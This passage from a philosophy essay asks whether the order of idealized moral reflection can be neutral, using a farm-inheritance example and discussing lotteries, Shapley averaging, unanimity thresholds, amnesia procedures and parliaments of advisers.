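# Whether Any Order of Moral Reflection Is Neutral

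## What it means to order reflection, and when the order matters

According to several theories in moral philosophy, what a person should value depends on what they would value after ideal reflection, a hypothetical process in which they learn the relevant facts, hear the arguments and have the experiences that bear on the question. Philosophers call the resulting values the person's extrapolated values. The process has to happen in some order. If the order affects the result, whoever sets it has some control over what the person counts as valuing, so it matters whether any order is neutral.

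Suppose Nora has to decide whether to take over her parents' farm. She has never seen its accounts, spent a winter there as an adult, or fully listened to her brother, who thinks the family should sell it and give the money to people in greater need. A version of Nora who had done all of this and thought it through might want the actual Nora to take the farm, or to let it go. This better informed Nora is her ideal adviser, and according to one family of theories, what the adviser wants for the actual Nora determines what is good for her. What the adviser wants for herself doesn't count, because she already knows everything about farming and has no use for an apprenticeship that the actual Nora may badly need.

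Idealizing subjectivism is the more general view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after idealization. Someone who believes in an independent truth about value could also consult an ideal adviser, but as a reliable guide to that truth. For the idealizing subjectivist, the fact that the person would value something after idealization is what makes it valuable. The view is attractive partly because Nora can still be wrong about what to value, since her present wishes may not survive reflection, without there being any moral facts beyond her own psychology. But it also makes the order of reflection matter more. If two orders lead to different values and there is an independent truth, at least one has led to a mistake, and it makes sense to ask which. The idealizing subjectivist has no such truth to check them against.

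A reflective step is one unit of reflection, such as learning a fact, hearing an argument, considering a case or having an experience. An order is the sequence in which a person takes a fixed set of steps. The designer is whoever specifies the procedure, including the steps, their order and the stopping point, and can be the reflecting person herself. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat where the person decides which questions to put to a superintelligent AI adviser, which simulated experiences to have and when to stop, which makes her largely her own designer. He contrasts the retreat with a decision tree of yes-or-no questions that the adviser composes in advance, taking over most of the designer's role.

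Designers also have to individuate steps, which means deciding what counts as one step rather than several, and what counts as the same step taken at another time. This takes judgment. Nora's winter on the farm could count as one experience or as ninety daily ones, and a winter there at twenty-five may not be the same step as one at sixty.

### The same steps, different values

Reflection is order-dependent if completing the same steps in a different sequence leads a person to different final values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this possibility. A person who will eventually learn every fact, read every novel and have every experience on a list might still arrive at very different values if she took some of them in the reverse order. Carlsmith allows that the paths may converge instead, but he takes order-dependence seriously because ordinary lives look contingent in this way. For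 example, someone falls for a new partner, moves to another state, picks up the partner's books and friends, and ends up with convictions that a different meeting would not have produced.

Stories like that are a little weaker as evidence than they seem, because in ordinary life an early step also changes which later steps happen, so the two possible lives differ in content as well as in order. Gloor gives a closer example, which is reading the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after the rationalist blog LessWrong instead of before it. He finds it noteworthy that ethical views in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, cluster by place and reflect differences in what people read first. This is suggestive, but people in Oxford and San Francisco differ in much besides the order of their reading. Experiments that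 present the same cases in different orders provide better evidence.

If order-dependence persists even in ideal reflection, it affects whether a person has determinate values at all. Gloor calls values under-defined when no fact about the person settles them uniquely. On his account, this can happen in two ways. She may still feel unsure at the end of reflection, or she may end up confident each time but with different values on different runs. Order-dependence produces the second kind if more than one order is acceptable. It comes in degrees. Nora might conclude under either of two orders that she should look after her parents, but reach different conclusions about how much she owes to strangers. Under-definedness is not always a misfortune, and Carlsmith's own view leaves a good deal to the person's present choice.

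### Steps that commute

It helps to treat a step as an operation on a person's state. Let s be Nora's state before reflection, including everything she believes, feels and cares about. Step A turns s into a new state, A(s), and step B turns that into B(A(s)). The opposite order gives A(B(s)). For these two steps and this starting point, order is irrelevant exactly when

B(A(s)) = A(B(s)),

that is, when the two operations commute. Adding 3 and adding 4 commute. Adding 3 and doubling do not: starting from 5, adding first gives 16 and doubling first gives 13.

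Two orders will never leave Nora in exactly the same state, because she will remember which step came first. Only the part of her state that contains her values needs to match. With a longer list, the order makes no difference to her values if every pair of steps commutes at every state she might reach, since swapping neighbouring steps can turn any order into any other. This is a demanding condition. Ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a single pair that fails to commute can make some of them lead to different values.

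There is a well-understood kind of reasoning that meets the condition. A Bayesian reasoner holds odds on a hypothesis and multiplies them, for each piece of evidence, by a likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose Nora starts with even odds that the farm will be solvent in ten years. A good soil report has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a gloomy price forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Her final odds are

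1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 if she reads the soil report first, and

1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 if she reads the forecast first.

Halfway through, her probability is 75% (odds of 3) in one sequence and about 33% (odds of 1/2) in the other, but both sequences end at 60%.

This works even if the two pieces of evidence are not independent. If the forecaster had seen the soil report, Nora should use the likelihood ratio of whichever she reads second, given the one she read first. The product is the same in either order because it equals the likelihood ratio of all the evidence together. But the evidence itself must be the same in both orders, and it won't be if bad news about prices changes what Nora asks the soil inspector, and so what he tells her.

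By this benchmark, an order effect in Nora's beliefs about soil and prices seems to be a lapse that a better reasoner would avoid. This is much less clear for her values, because a winter on the farm may make her fond of the place as well as inform her about farming. To treat that fondness as just more evidence about her extrapolated values, she needs there to be a fact about where ideal reflection would take her. If where she ends up depends on the order, there is no single fact of that kind until somebody chooses an order.

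### How early steps can harden

An invented example shows how the order of two steps can matter. Nora's attachment to the principle that family comes before strangers is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Step A, a winter spent caring for her father, adds 0.3. Step B, her brother's argument for giving the money away, subtracts 0.3. With only these changes, both orders return her to 0.5. The order matters if we add a rule that once her attachment is at least 0.65 or at most 0.35, every later step moves it only a third as far.

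| Order | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Nora has had the same winter and heard the same argument in both rows, but she ends with a settled attachment to the principle in the first row and a settled opposition to it in the second.

The gap depends on how much a settled attachment resists later steps. If those steps move it by a fraction r of the normal distance, the two orders end 0.6 × (1 − r) apart. That is zero when a settled attachment still moves the full distance, 0.4 in the table, and 0.6 when it can't move. The order would also make no difference if the steps were too weak to reach a threshold, as with two opposed steps of 0.1 each.

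The example is based on a model of deliberation that Gloor suggests. In his model, a person's attachment to moral principles strengthens whenever she reaches reflective equilibrium, the point at which her principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together given everything she has considered so far. His model has no numbers, and the fixed thresholds here are a crude stand-in for his equilibria.

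One could object that in ideal reflection Nora would keep an open mind until she had heard everything, and only then form convictions. That would remove the order effect in the example, but it would also leave her at 0.5, with no settled view about her family. Gloor argues more generally that reflection has to produce an outcome eventually, so it must become more conservative as it nears its end. If moral realism were true, he thinks, the time to form convictions would be when one knows enough to see the right answer, but otherwise he sees no ideal moment that holds for everyone. Without such a moment, the designer has to decide when attachments may harden as well as which steps come first, and Nora could end up in either row of the table without any mistake of fact or logic. How far real attachments behave like this is an empirical question.

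### Three senses of "neutral"

Political philosophers have long debated whether the state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good life, and some distinctions from that debate are useful here. Richard Arneson notes in *Liberal Neutrality on the Good* that defenders of state neutrality see it as the generalization of religious tolerance. A tolerant state, as *Neutrality and Utility* (Arneson 1990) describes it, does not pursue policies aimed at favouring one sect over another. But defenders and critics have often meant different things by "neutrality". In the usual exchange, as Tahzib (2019) describes it in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, critics object that every political arrangement helps some ways of life more than others, and defenders reply that they only ever wanted neutral justifications.

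Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes the main kinds of state neutrality. A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception. It violates neutrality of effects when its policy makes some conception more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, without offsetting policies for the rivals. Aim and justification are easy to confuse, but Tahzib takes aims to concern the reasons that actually move the state, and justifications to concern the reasons that count in favour of what it does.

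A state religion shows how the senses come apart. Suppose a government establishes Buddhism because it expects a shared creed to keep the peace, with no opinion about whether Buddhism is true. This is the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example, and Joseph Raz and Arneson have made the same kind of argument. On the usual reading the policy is neutral in aim and in justification, and yet it seems plainly non-neutral. (Kramer disagrees about the aim, since the government has deliberately favoured one creed as a means.)

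The case violates neutrality of effect, but so does nearly everything else. Patten, following Will Kymlicka and Arneson, points out that even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their members. John Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable. Raz raised the further difficulty of choosing a baseline. Equal numbers of adherents for every faith would be an odd target in the United Kingdom, where, by Tahzib's figures, 60% of people are Christian and 2% Hindu. Preserving the present proportions would protect whatever earlier, non-neutral policies had produced.

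For reflection, the three senses become these:

- An order is neutral in aim if the designer did not choose it in order to favour any particular final values.
- It is neutral in justification if the reasons given for it do not rest on values that are themselves in dispute.
- It is neutral in effect if it does not make any final values more likely than another acceptable order would.

Nora's two steps can illustrate each failure. Suppose a designer schedules the winter before the argument because he wants her to put family first. His order fails on aim, even if he says he only followed the alphabet. Another designer may have no view about where Nora should end up, but put the argument first because he thinks she should consider impartial reasoning before affection takes hold. His order fails on justification. A clerk who actually follows the alphabet passes both tests, but his order still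 fails on effect, because it takes Nora to 0.7 when the reverse order would have taken her to 0.3.

Giving every step one turn is not enough to make an order of reflection neutral. Patten prefers roughly this kind of neutrality, which he calls neutrality of treatment: the state should accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the results. In his example, softball and cricket players can book a public field on the same terms, although there are too few cricketers to make up a game. Nora's steps also get equal turns, but whichever comes first moves her three times as far as the other.

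The baseline problem also arises here, in a milder form. An order of reflection can be compared with the other acceptable orders, but someone has to decide which orders are acceptable. It seems reasonable to rule out hearing a rebuttal before the argument it answers, but other exclusions will be more contentious. Once the acceptable orders are settled, each is neutral in effect if they all lead to the same values. If two fixed orders among them reliably lead to different values, neither is neutral in effect.

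Liberals can often accept state policies with unequal effects, because citizens keep their own conceptions of the good even when the policies make them easier or harder to pursue. This defense is weaker for reflection, because the order affects which conception a person ends up with and, for the idealizing subjectivist, the result determines what is good for that person. Each proposed default order (random, chronological, chosen by the person, or most important first) therefore needs testing for neutrality in effect as well as in aim and justification.

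## Random order, and procedures meant to cancel the effect of order

A designer who chooses the order of Nora's steps may also be determining her values. He could avoid the choice by drawing an order at random. He could also put her through every order and combine the results, or make her forget each step before she takes the next.

### The case for a lottery

The political theorist Peter Stone gives the best argument for drawing lots in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). He argues that a lottery keeps both good and bad reasons out of a decision, so it would be a foolish way to choose a surgeon. But sometimes good reasons don't narrow the options to one, and then any reason for choosing among the rest will be a bad one, such as favouritism, a bribe or a prejudice the chooser hasn't noticed. Stone calls this exclusion of bad reasons the sanitizing effect of a lottery.

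This seems to fit the ordering of reflection well. Suppose Nora's designer has excluded the plainly flawed orders and has no reason left to prefer starting with the winter or with her brother's argument. If he picks one anyway, his own opinions about families may determine his choice. Alphabetical order protects against this only partly, because anyone who wants the winter to come first can label it "agricultural experience", whereas renaming the steps can't influence a fair draw.

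John Broome's article *Fairness* (1990) offers a different argument. Broome holds that a person has a claim to a good when it is owed to her in particular, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, neither can have half of it, but a lottery can give each an equal chance, which Broome regards as a kind of surrogate for the kidney. Orders of reflection have no such claim to an equal chance, since nobody wrongs an order by passing over it. The people with something at stake are Nora, her father, her brother and the strangers who might receive the money. If they have claims, these concern what she ends up doing, not the sequence in which she thinks about it. Stone's argument doesn't depend on anyone having a claim, so it gives better support for choosing the order by lottery.

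A lottery over acceptable orders is neutral in aim, and close to neutral in justification, since the designer uses it only because he has no further reason to prefer one order to another. Neutrality in effect is harder. In the toy example, where a settled attachment moves only a third as far as an unsettled one, Nora has an even chance of ending at 0.7 or at 0.3. The lottery is even-handed before the draw, but the order it selects then takes her to the same place as if the designer had picked that order on purpose.

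Using the lottery to define what is good for Nora raises a further problem. Ideal reflection is hypothetical, so nobody draws an order. Asking what she would value if someone had drawn one at random is like asking how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. On the usual view, there is no answer beyond the probabilities. Someone could hold a real draw, but then whether Nora should put her father first would depend on the result of that draw.

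### A fair draw needs a list

The main objection to the lottery is that a uniform draw needs a list of steps, which the designer writes. Suppose he splits Nora's winter into two halves, each adding 0.15 to her attachment to putting family first, while her brother's argument still subtracts 0.3. Because the two halves are interchangeable, there are three equally likely patterns. If both halves come first, her attachment rises from 0.5 to 0.65, which is just enough to settle her, and then to 0.7, before the argument lowers it to 0.6. If the argument comes between the halves, her attachment moves to 0.65, then 0.55, then 0.6. If the argument comes first, her attachment falls to 0.2, and the two halves raise it only to 0.3.

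| The designer's list | Where the equally likely patterns end | Chance of ending in favour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winter, one argument | 0.7, 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Winter in two steps of 0.15 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Winter in three steps of 0.1 | 0.3, 0.367, 0.633, 0.633 | 1/2 | 0.483 |
| Argument in two steps of 0.15 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

Splitting the winter in two raises the chance that Nora ends up in favour from 1/2 to 2/3, because half a winter is enough to settle her view and a half-winter now comes first two times out of three. A designer with the opposite sympathies could instead split the argument, perhaps into a premise about need and a premise about duty, and lower the chance to 1/3. The draw is fair in every case. Splitting a step more finely doesn't always increase its influence, since with three pieces the chance returns to 1/2.

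The mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a similar puzzle in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4. Nora's problem is milder in one respect, because her list is finite and a uniform draw from it is well defined once the designer has written it down. But in both cases "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which possibilities are equally likely.

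The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has a solution. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on either, and only 1/2 meets that condition. One could similarly require that splitting a step leave the odds unchanged. The designer could keep the pieces of the winter together as a block and toss a coin to decide whether the block or the argument comes first. Each would then have a 1/2 chance of coming first, however finely he divided the block. But he would have to know that December and February belong to one block and that the argument is separate from it. If Nora's cousin also wants her to give the money away, for slightly different reasons, it is unclear whether the cousin's argument is a new step or part of the brother's.

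Counting by the hour is worse, though it looks more objective. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so if the designer shuffles these with a single hour of argument, the argument has a 1 in 2,161 chance of coming first. This rule heavily favors long experiences over short ones, which would be hard to justify without some view about how much long experiences matter.

### When the second experience is a different experience

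Shuffling steps also assumes that a step stays the same when it moves. Marc Lange has questioned a similar assumption in a debate about Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule Richard Jeffrey devised for evidence that leaves a person uncertain about what she has observed. For instance, Nora starts out 50% confident that a field has good soil. A glance at dusk raises her confidence to 80%, and her other beliefs adjust to fit. A second glance then lowers it to 40%. If the glances had come in the reverse order, she would have ended at 80%. Critics saw this as a fault in the rule, because the same experiences seemed to lead to different beliefs.

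Lange replied in *Calibration and the Epistemological Role of Bayesian Conditionalization* (2000) that they aren't the same experiences. A glance that brings Nora down from 80% to 40% must have been much more discouraging than one that brings her from 50% to 40%. She begins at odds of 1, and the first glance multiplies them by 4. To bring her to 40%, which is odds of 2/3, the second glance has to multiply them by 1/6. If this same discouraging glance had come first, it would have taken her to odds of 1/6, or about 14%, and the encouraging one would then have brought her to 2/3. Carl Wagner (2002) showed more generally that updates of this kind commute if we identify each experience by the factor by which it multiplies the odds, not by the probability that results.

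The same reply may apply to values. If Nora hears her brother's argument before her winter on the farm, the winter might be a different experience, in which she notices the cost of every repair and thinks about who else could have used the money. In that case the two orders contain different steps, and the apparent order-dependence is only a difference in content.

This rescues the theory in name, but it doesn't help the lottery. If the winter that follows the argument counts as a separate step, the designer can't move it to the front, so he has no fixed set of steps to shuffle. He also keeps his influence, because he now decides which of two winters Nora has. The analogy is also incomplete. In Lange's reply, we can use likelihood ratios to tell when two experiences carry the same evidence. In the toy example, the winter adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. It could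 be a different winter, or it could be the same winter and Nora had hardened, and we have nothing like a likelihood ratio to decide between them.

### Averaging over every order

The designer could put Nora through every order and average the results, instead of drawing one order at random. That removes the luck and gives the hypothetical question a definite answer.

The formal model for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine that the partners arrive one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the group's earnings rise on her arrival. Her credit depends on who is already there, so Shapley averages it over every order of arrival. With n partners, partner i receives

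φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and v gives the earnings of each possible group. Shapley's groups earn the same amount whatever order their members arrived in, which isn't true of Nora's steps, so the model is not an exact fit. But we can average in the same way. Her winter adds 0.3 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.2. The argument subtracts 0.3 or 0.1, for an average of −0.2. The two cancel, and her average final attachment is 0.5.

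Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. One of them, symmetry, requires that two partners receive the same share if they would add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them. Their names and their places in the queue make no difference. Averaging does something similar for Nora, since every step takes every position equally often and none has an advantage from coming early. This protects against a designer who tampers with the sequence.

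Averaging over all orders doesn't prevent someone from changing the result by dividing the items on the list differently. Suppose two partners earn 1 together and nothing apart, so that each receives 1/2. If one partner splits into two people, and the venture needs all three, each person receives 1/3, so the two halves together receive 2/3. Nora's average can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose her winter stays the same length but is split into three steps of 0.1. Her average then falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.483, because one short stay on the farm isn't enough to settle her, and an argument that comes straight afterwards still has its full force. The winter's average contribution falls from 0.2 to about 0.183, while the argument's stays at −0.2.

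A more basic worry is that the average may not describe a view Nora would accept. She started at 0.5, but each of the two original orders leads her to a conviction, and after either one she would reject the indifference that the average implies. Averaging also needs a common scale, and there may be no halfway point if one order leaves her thinking mainly about loyalty and another mainly about welfare.

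Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, discusses a related problem for theories on which moral facts depend on the idealized preferences of a community of advisers. If the advisers can still rank the options differently after idealization, the theory needs a way to aggregate their rankings. The versions of Nora that result from different orders of reflection form a small community of this kind, and they may disagree even though they share a past.

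### Keeping what the orders agree on

A more cautious designer would keep only the values that Nora reaches under every order of reflection, or under most of them, and treat the rest as unsettled instead of seeking a compromise between them.

This is close to an idea in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes a goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses the word "spread" for the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated wishes, and more spread means less guidance for the AI. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on factors that nobody can compute. The proposal deals mainly with agreement between people, and spread can come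 from many sources, but a value that Nora reaches under some orders and not others is a clear case of it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. Most choices that people reflect on lie somewhere between these extremes. Nora might conclude under every order that someone must look after her father, but she could have known that without ideal reflection. She wanted to know whether to take over the farm, and the procedure could easily leave that unanswered because different orders lead to different conclusions.

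Unanimity does have an advantage over lotteries and averages. Suppose a designer splits a step into pieces that have the same effect as the whole when Nora takes them one after another. Every order on the old list then has a counterpart on the new one, which also contains many more orders. The split can therefore destroy unanimous agreement but can't create it, so nobody can produce a unanimous verdict for the farm by dividing up the winter. But a designer who wants to block a verdict only has to find one acceptable order that leads to a different one, and splitting steps gives him more orders to search.

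If a principle needs the support of only "most" orders, splitting a step can also create agreement. Half the orders favour putting family first when the winter is one step, but two-thirds do when it is split into two. With a 60% threshold, the principle would therefore be among Nora's extrapolated values on the second list but not on the first, while with a 75% threshold it would be excluded on both.

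Logic limits the choice of threshold. Suppose that after one order Nora believes that family comes first and that if it does, she should take the farm, so she concludes that she should take it. After another, she still puts family first but denies that this settles the matter, and decides against the farm. After a third, she agrees that she should take the farm if family comes first, but she doesn't put family first, and again decides against it. Each set of beliefs is consistent. But in two of the three she puts family first, in two she believes that if family comes first she should take the farm, and in two she decides against taking it, so a majority rule would give her a contradictory set of values.

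A higher threshold prevents this. If k statements can't all be true together, a consistent Nora rejects at least one of them after every order, so at least one of them has the support of no more than (k − 1)/k of the orders. Requiring more than two-thirds therefore rules out contradictions among three statements, and requiring more than nine-tenths rules them out among ten. The more complicated Nora's values are, the closer to unanimity the designer has to set the threshold, and the fewer statements he can expect to keep.

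Above this minimum, someone still has to choose the threshold. If the designer sets it, he decides how much of Nora's reflection counts. If Nora sets it beforehand, her unreflective judgment governs the outcome. If she sets it afterwards, the Noras who come out of different orders may disagree about it. Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to require strong agreement before acting but to let weaker opposition stop it, which is sensible when the alternative is letting an AI remake the world on weak evidence. This is less helpful to Nora, because refusing the farm means selling it, and her parents can't wait indefinitely. When there isn't enough agreement, some default determines the outcome, and that default may favour one side.

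### Forgetting each life before the next

The order of two steps matters only if the earlier one changes how Nora responds to the later one. So the designer might have her spend the winter on the farm, erase every memory of it and every change it made in her, and then have her hear her brother's argument in the state she started from. In the notation for steps, this gives A(s) and B(s) separately and never B(A(s)), so the order makes no difference.

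David Sobel considers a procedure of this kind in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), an influential attack on ideal adviser theories. He argues that defining a person's well-being by the preferences she would have if fully informed is unworkable. Each step in the procedure is a whole life. An adviser comparing the lives open to Nora needs to know what each would be like, and Sobel holds that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has lived them.

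In the serial version of the procedure, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But living one life can leave her unable to live another as Nora would have lived it. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Stephen Campbell (2006) imagines an adviser whose possible lives all include the year 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination shocks her the first time. By the tenth life she expects it, so she no longer learns how it would feel to someone who didn't.

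In the amnesia version, Nora forgets each life before she starts the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This prevents earlier lives from affecting later ones, but it doesn't change the order of events within each life. A life in which she farms at twenty-five and studies philosophy at sixty is a different life on the list from one in which she does the reverse. Forgetting is also unsuitable for many of the smaller steps in reflection, because Nora can't judge a rebuttal if she has forgotten the argument it answers.

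Even where amnesia works, it produces separate verdicts that someone has to combine. In the toy example, the winter alone takes Nora to 0.8 and the argument alone takes her to 0.2. Sobel calls this sort of difficulty "too many voices". *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, presents the objection in terms of idealized versions of a person at different times of her life, who may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, weighing them against each other requires some way to set the weights, and assuming that they agree needs justification. The same problems arise for the verdicts that an amnesiac adviser forms in her different lives.

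The adviser might combine them herself when her memories come back. Sobel has two objections to this, which Muehlhauser and Williamson also set out. First, suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike having lived it, so she may misjudge the life even though she remembers it. Second, the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps no one who stayed sane through all this would be similar enough to Nora to speak for her. If the memories come back one at a time, their order may also matter, in which case amnesia hasn't solved the problem it was meant to solve.

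Connie Rosati raised a related doubt about who is left to make the comparison. Rosati (1995) writes that, on the theories she criticizes, full information is supposed to lift us out of our particular perspectives into a bird's-eye view of our possible lives. In a review of her article, Kurt Norlin explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, whereas choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over a life of obtuseness changes what she can appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might be such a chameleon that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin (1995) also notes that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. Sobel, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, similarly argues that the limitations full information removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

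Yudkowsky rejects the premise that the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an adviser that predicts what each life would be like and judges it by his present values, including his present concern for his future selves. This adviser needs no sequence of lives and no amnesia. But the values a person happens to start with then take precedence over everything she might learn by experience, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that his suggestion mostly moves the difficulty to specifying the adviser.

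### Rating lives by how they feel

Campbell defends the amnesia version by giving the adviser an easier task. The adviser says only how satisfying each life feels from the inside, which Campbell calls its phenomenal well-being, and not which life she wants for Nora. She can enter any life as often as she likes, but she never remembers the others while she is in it. She then compares the lives in pairs, and a life gets two points for each win, one for each tie and none for a loss.

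The points deal with comparisons that are too close to call. Suppose she can't tell whether life X is more satisfying than life Y, or Y than Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X gets 3 points, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1, which is the right order if satisfaction has an underlying scale. Campbell thinks different advisers should converge on the same rough ranking because the satisfaction is already in the experiences, and they only have to detect it. If they all agree, it doesn't matter how many advisers there are.

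Campbell is aware of order effects. Someone tasting thirty-one flavours of ice cream may rank a flavour lower after mint chocolate chip than after an invented flavour called Lima Bean Delight. His solution is to let the taster, Mary, relive each tasting exactly as it happened, as many times as she needs. This should give her a reliable ranking of the tastings, whatever order she compares them in. But the effect of whatever she ate just before is part of each tasting she ranks, so the original sequence still affects her answer if she wants to know which flavour is best.

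The reply also leaves much of Nora's question unanswered, because she wants to know what to value, and how good each life would feel is only part of that. Campbell grants that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that most people, even when idealized, would hopefully not want it for themselves. Krister Bykvist takes a similar approach in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that what counts is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, and that her preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her. On this view, no single adviser has to prefer one life to another, but ranking the lives still requires Nora's attitudes within them to be comparable.

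Campbell's argument for convergence depends on there being a fact about satisfaction for the advisers to discover. He says in a footnote that if there is no such fact, the problem of too many voices returns, and that he knows of no adequate solution. For idealizing subjectivists, there is no such fact about value to discover, because nothing makes a life valuable for Nora before her idealized attitudes do.

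If there is no underlying fact, the result of his scoring system depends on which lives are listed. Suppose Nora's informed preferences are circular, so that she prefers farming to teaching, teaching to medicine, and medicine to farming. Each life gets 2 points. Now the designer adds a second medical life, almost identical to the first and tied with it. Teaching then wins with 4 points because it beats both medical lives, which have 3 points each, while farming stays at 2.

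### A parliament of advisers

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose to combine the voices by negotiation. They adapt a 2009 suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a person unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's version, the delegates are versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. They vote on what the person should do and make trades with one another. Since each delegate follows only one path, none needs amnesia, so Sobel's objections to it don't apply.

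Trading improves on averaging. A Nora who cares intensely about keeping her father at home and only mildly about the land could agree with a Nora who cares mostly about giving money away to sell the fields, keep the house and donate the proceeds. Neither an average attachment of 0.5 nor a list of points of agreement would have produced that plan.

A parliament still needs rules for assigning seats, and those rules bring back the earlier problems. Bostrom gives delegates seats in proportion to the probability that their theories are true, but orders of reflection can't be true or false, so they have no such probabilities. If each order gets one seat, Nora's parliament is deadlocked at one vote each. If the designer splits the winter in two and gives each of the three patterns a seat, the supporters of family win two to one. Muehlhauser and Williamson raise a version of this problem when they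 note that, if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random could let insane delegates decide the vote.

The sequence of votes can matter as well. Suppose three delegates rank the options as follows:

- Delegate 1: keep the farm, sell it, lease it.
- Delegate 2: sell it, lease it, keep it.
- Delegate 3: lease it, keep it, sell it.

A majority prefers keeping the farm to selling it, a majority prefers selling to leasing, and a majority prefers leasing to keeping. If the parliament compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides what happens to the farm. Trades between delegates might break this cycle, but what each delegate can get in a trade depends on what happens if they fail to agree, and the designer has to specify that too.

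A commenter on the article asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within a person when few people accept it as a final solution to comparisons between people. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognize that the two problems are closely related. They also concede that no delegate has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge how the value of her own compares with that of the others. They defend the parliament as a way to help an AI find out what is good for a person, accurately enough to produce a good future, rather than as a definition of what is good. Such a method, they argue, can be useful despite flaws that would be fatal in a definition.

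This is a reasonable defense if what would make Nora's life go well doesn't depend on what the parliament decides. A parliament that gives slightly different answers under different seating plans could then still be good evidence about it, just as several imperfect thermometers can be good evidence about the temperature. But the idealizing subjectivist can't treat the answers as evidence of a value that existed beforehand. If Nora's values are whatever the parliament would decide, the seating plan and the agenda help determine what they are.

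## Following the order of a life or of history

A lottery, an average and a parliament all depend on a list of steps, and whoever writes the list can influence the result. Chronological order may not avoid this influence, because at least three different orders could count as chronological, even though many steps already have dates.

A biographical order presents the steps in the sequence in which the person would have met them anyway. A historical order presents arguments and discoveries in the sequence in which humanity came upon them. A prerequisite order requires only that each step come after whatever the person needs in order to understand it.

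These orders can differ even when there are only two steps, as in Gloor's example of reading Parfit and Singer before or after LessWrong. In historical order the philosophers come first, since Singer's article on famine relief appeared in 1972, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984 and LessWrong in 2009. In biographical order the reader starts with whatever she found first, which may well be the blog if she grew up online. Prerequisites don't determine which to read first, because she can follow most of either without the other.

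### What prerequisites leave open

Prerequisites are the easiest to defend. Nobody needs a view about family duty to accept that Nora should hear her brother's argument before a rebuttal of it. But prerequisites give only a partial order, which leaves the sequence of some pairs of steps open.

Suppose Nora has four steps to take: the winter on the farm, her brother's argument, a rebuttal of the argument, and a study of the farm's accounts. She can take them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders. If the only requirement is that the argument come before the rebuttal, swapping those two steps pairs each order that meets the requirement with one that breaks it, so exactly half, 12, remain.

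If Nora also needs the winter to make sense of the accounts, the number of possible orders falls to 6. The winter comes before the argument in three of these and after it in the other three, so the prerequisites don't settle which comes first, and that order decided her values in the toy example. Ten steps with five separate requirements of this kind still have 113,400 possible orders.

A designer could add prerequisites until only one order remained, but he would soon be adding disputed ones. Nora's father may think that nobody can understand what giving up the farm means without first working there through a winter, while her brother may think that nobody can judge such a winter fairly without first understanding what the money could do for strangers. Each would be presenting a view about what matters as if it were a fact about how people come to understand things.

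### The order of discovery

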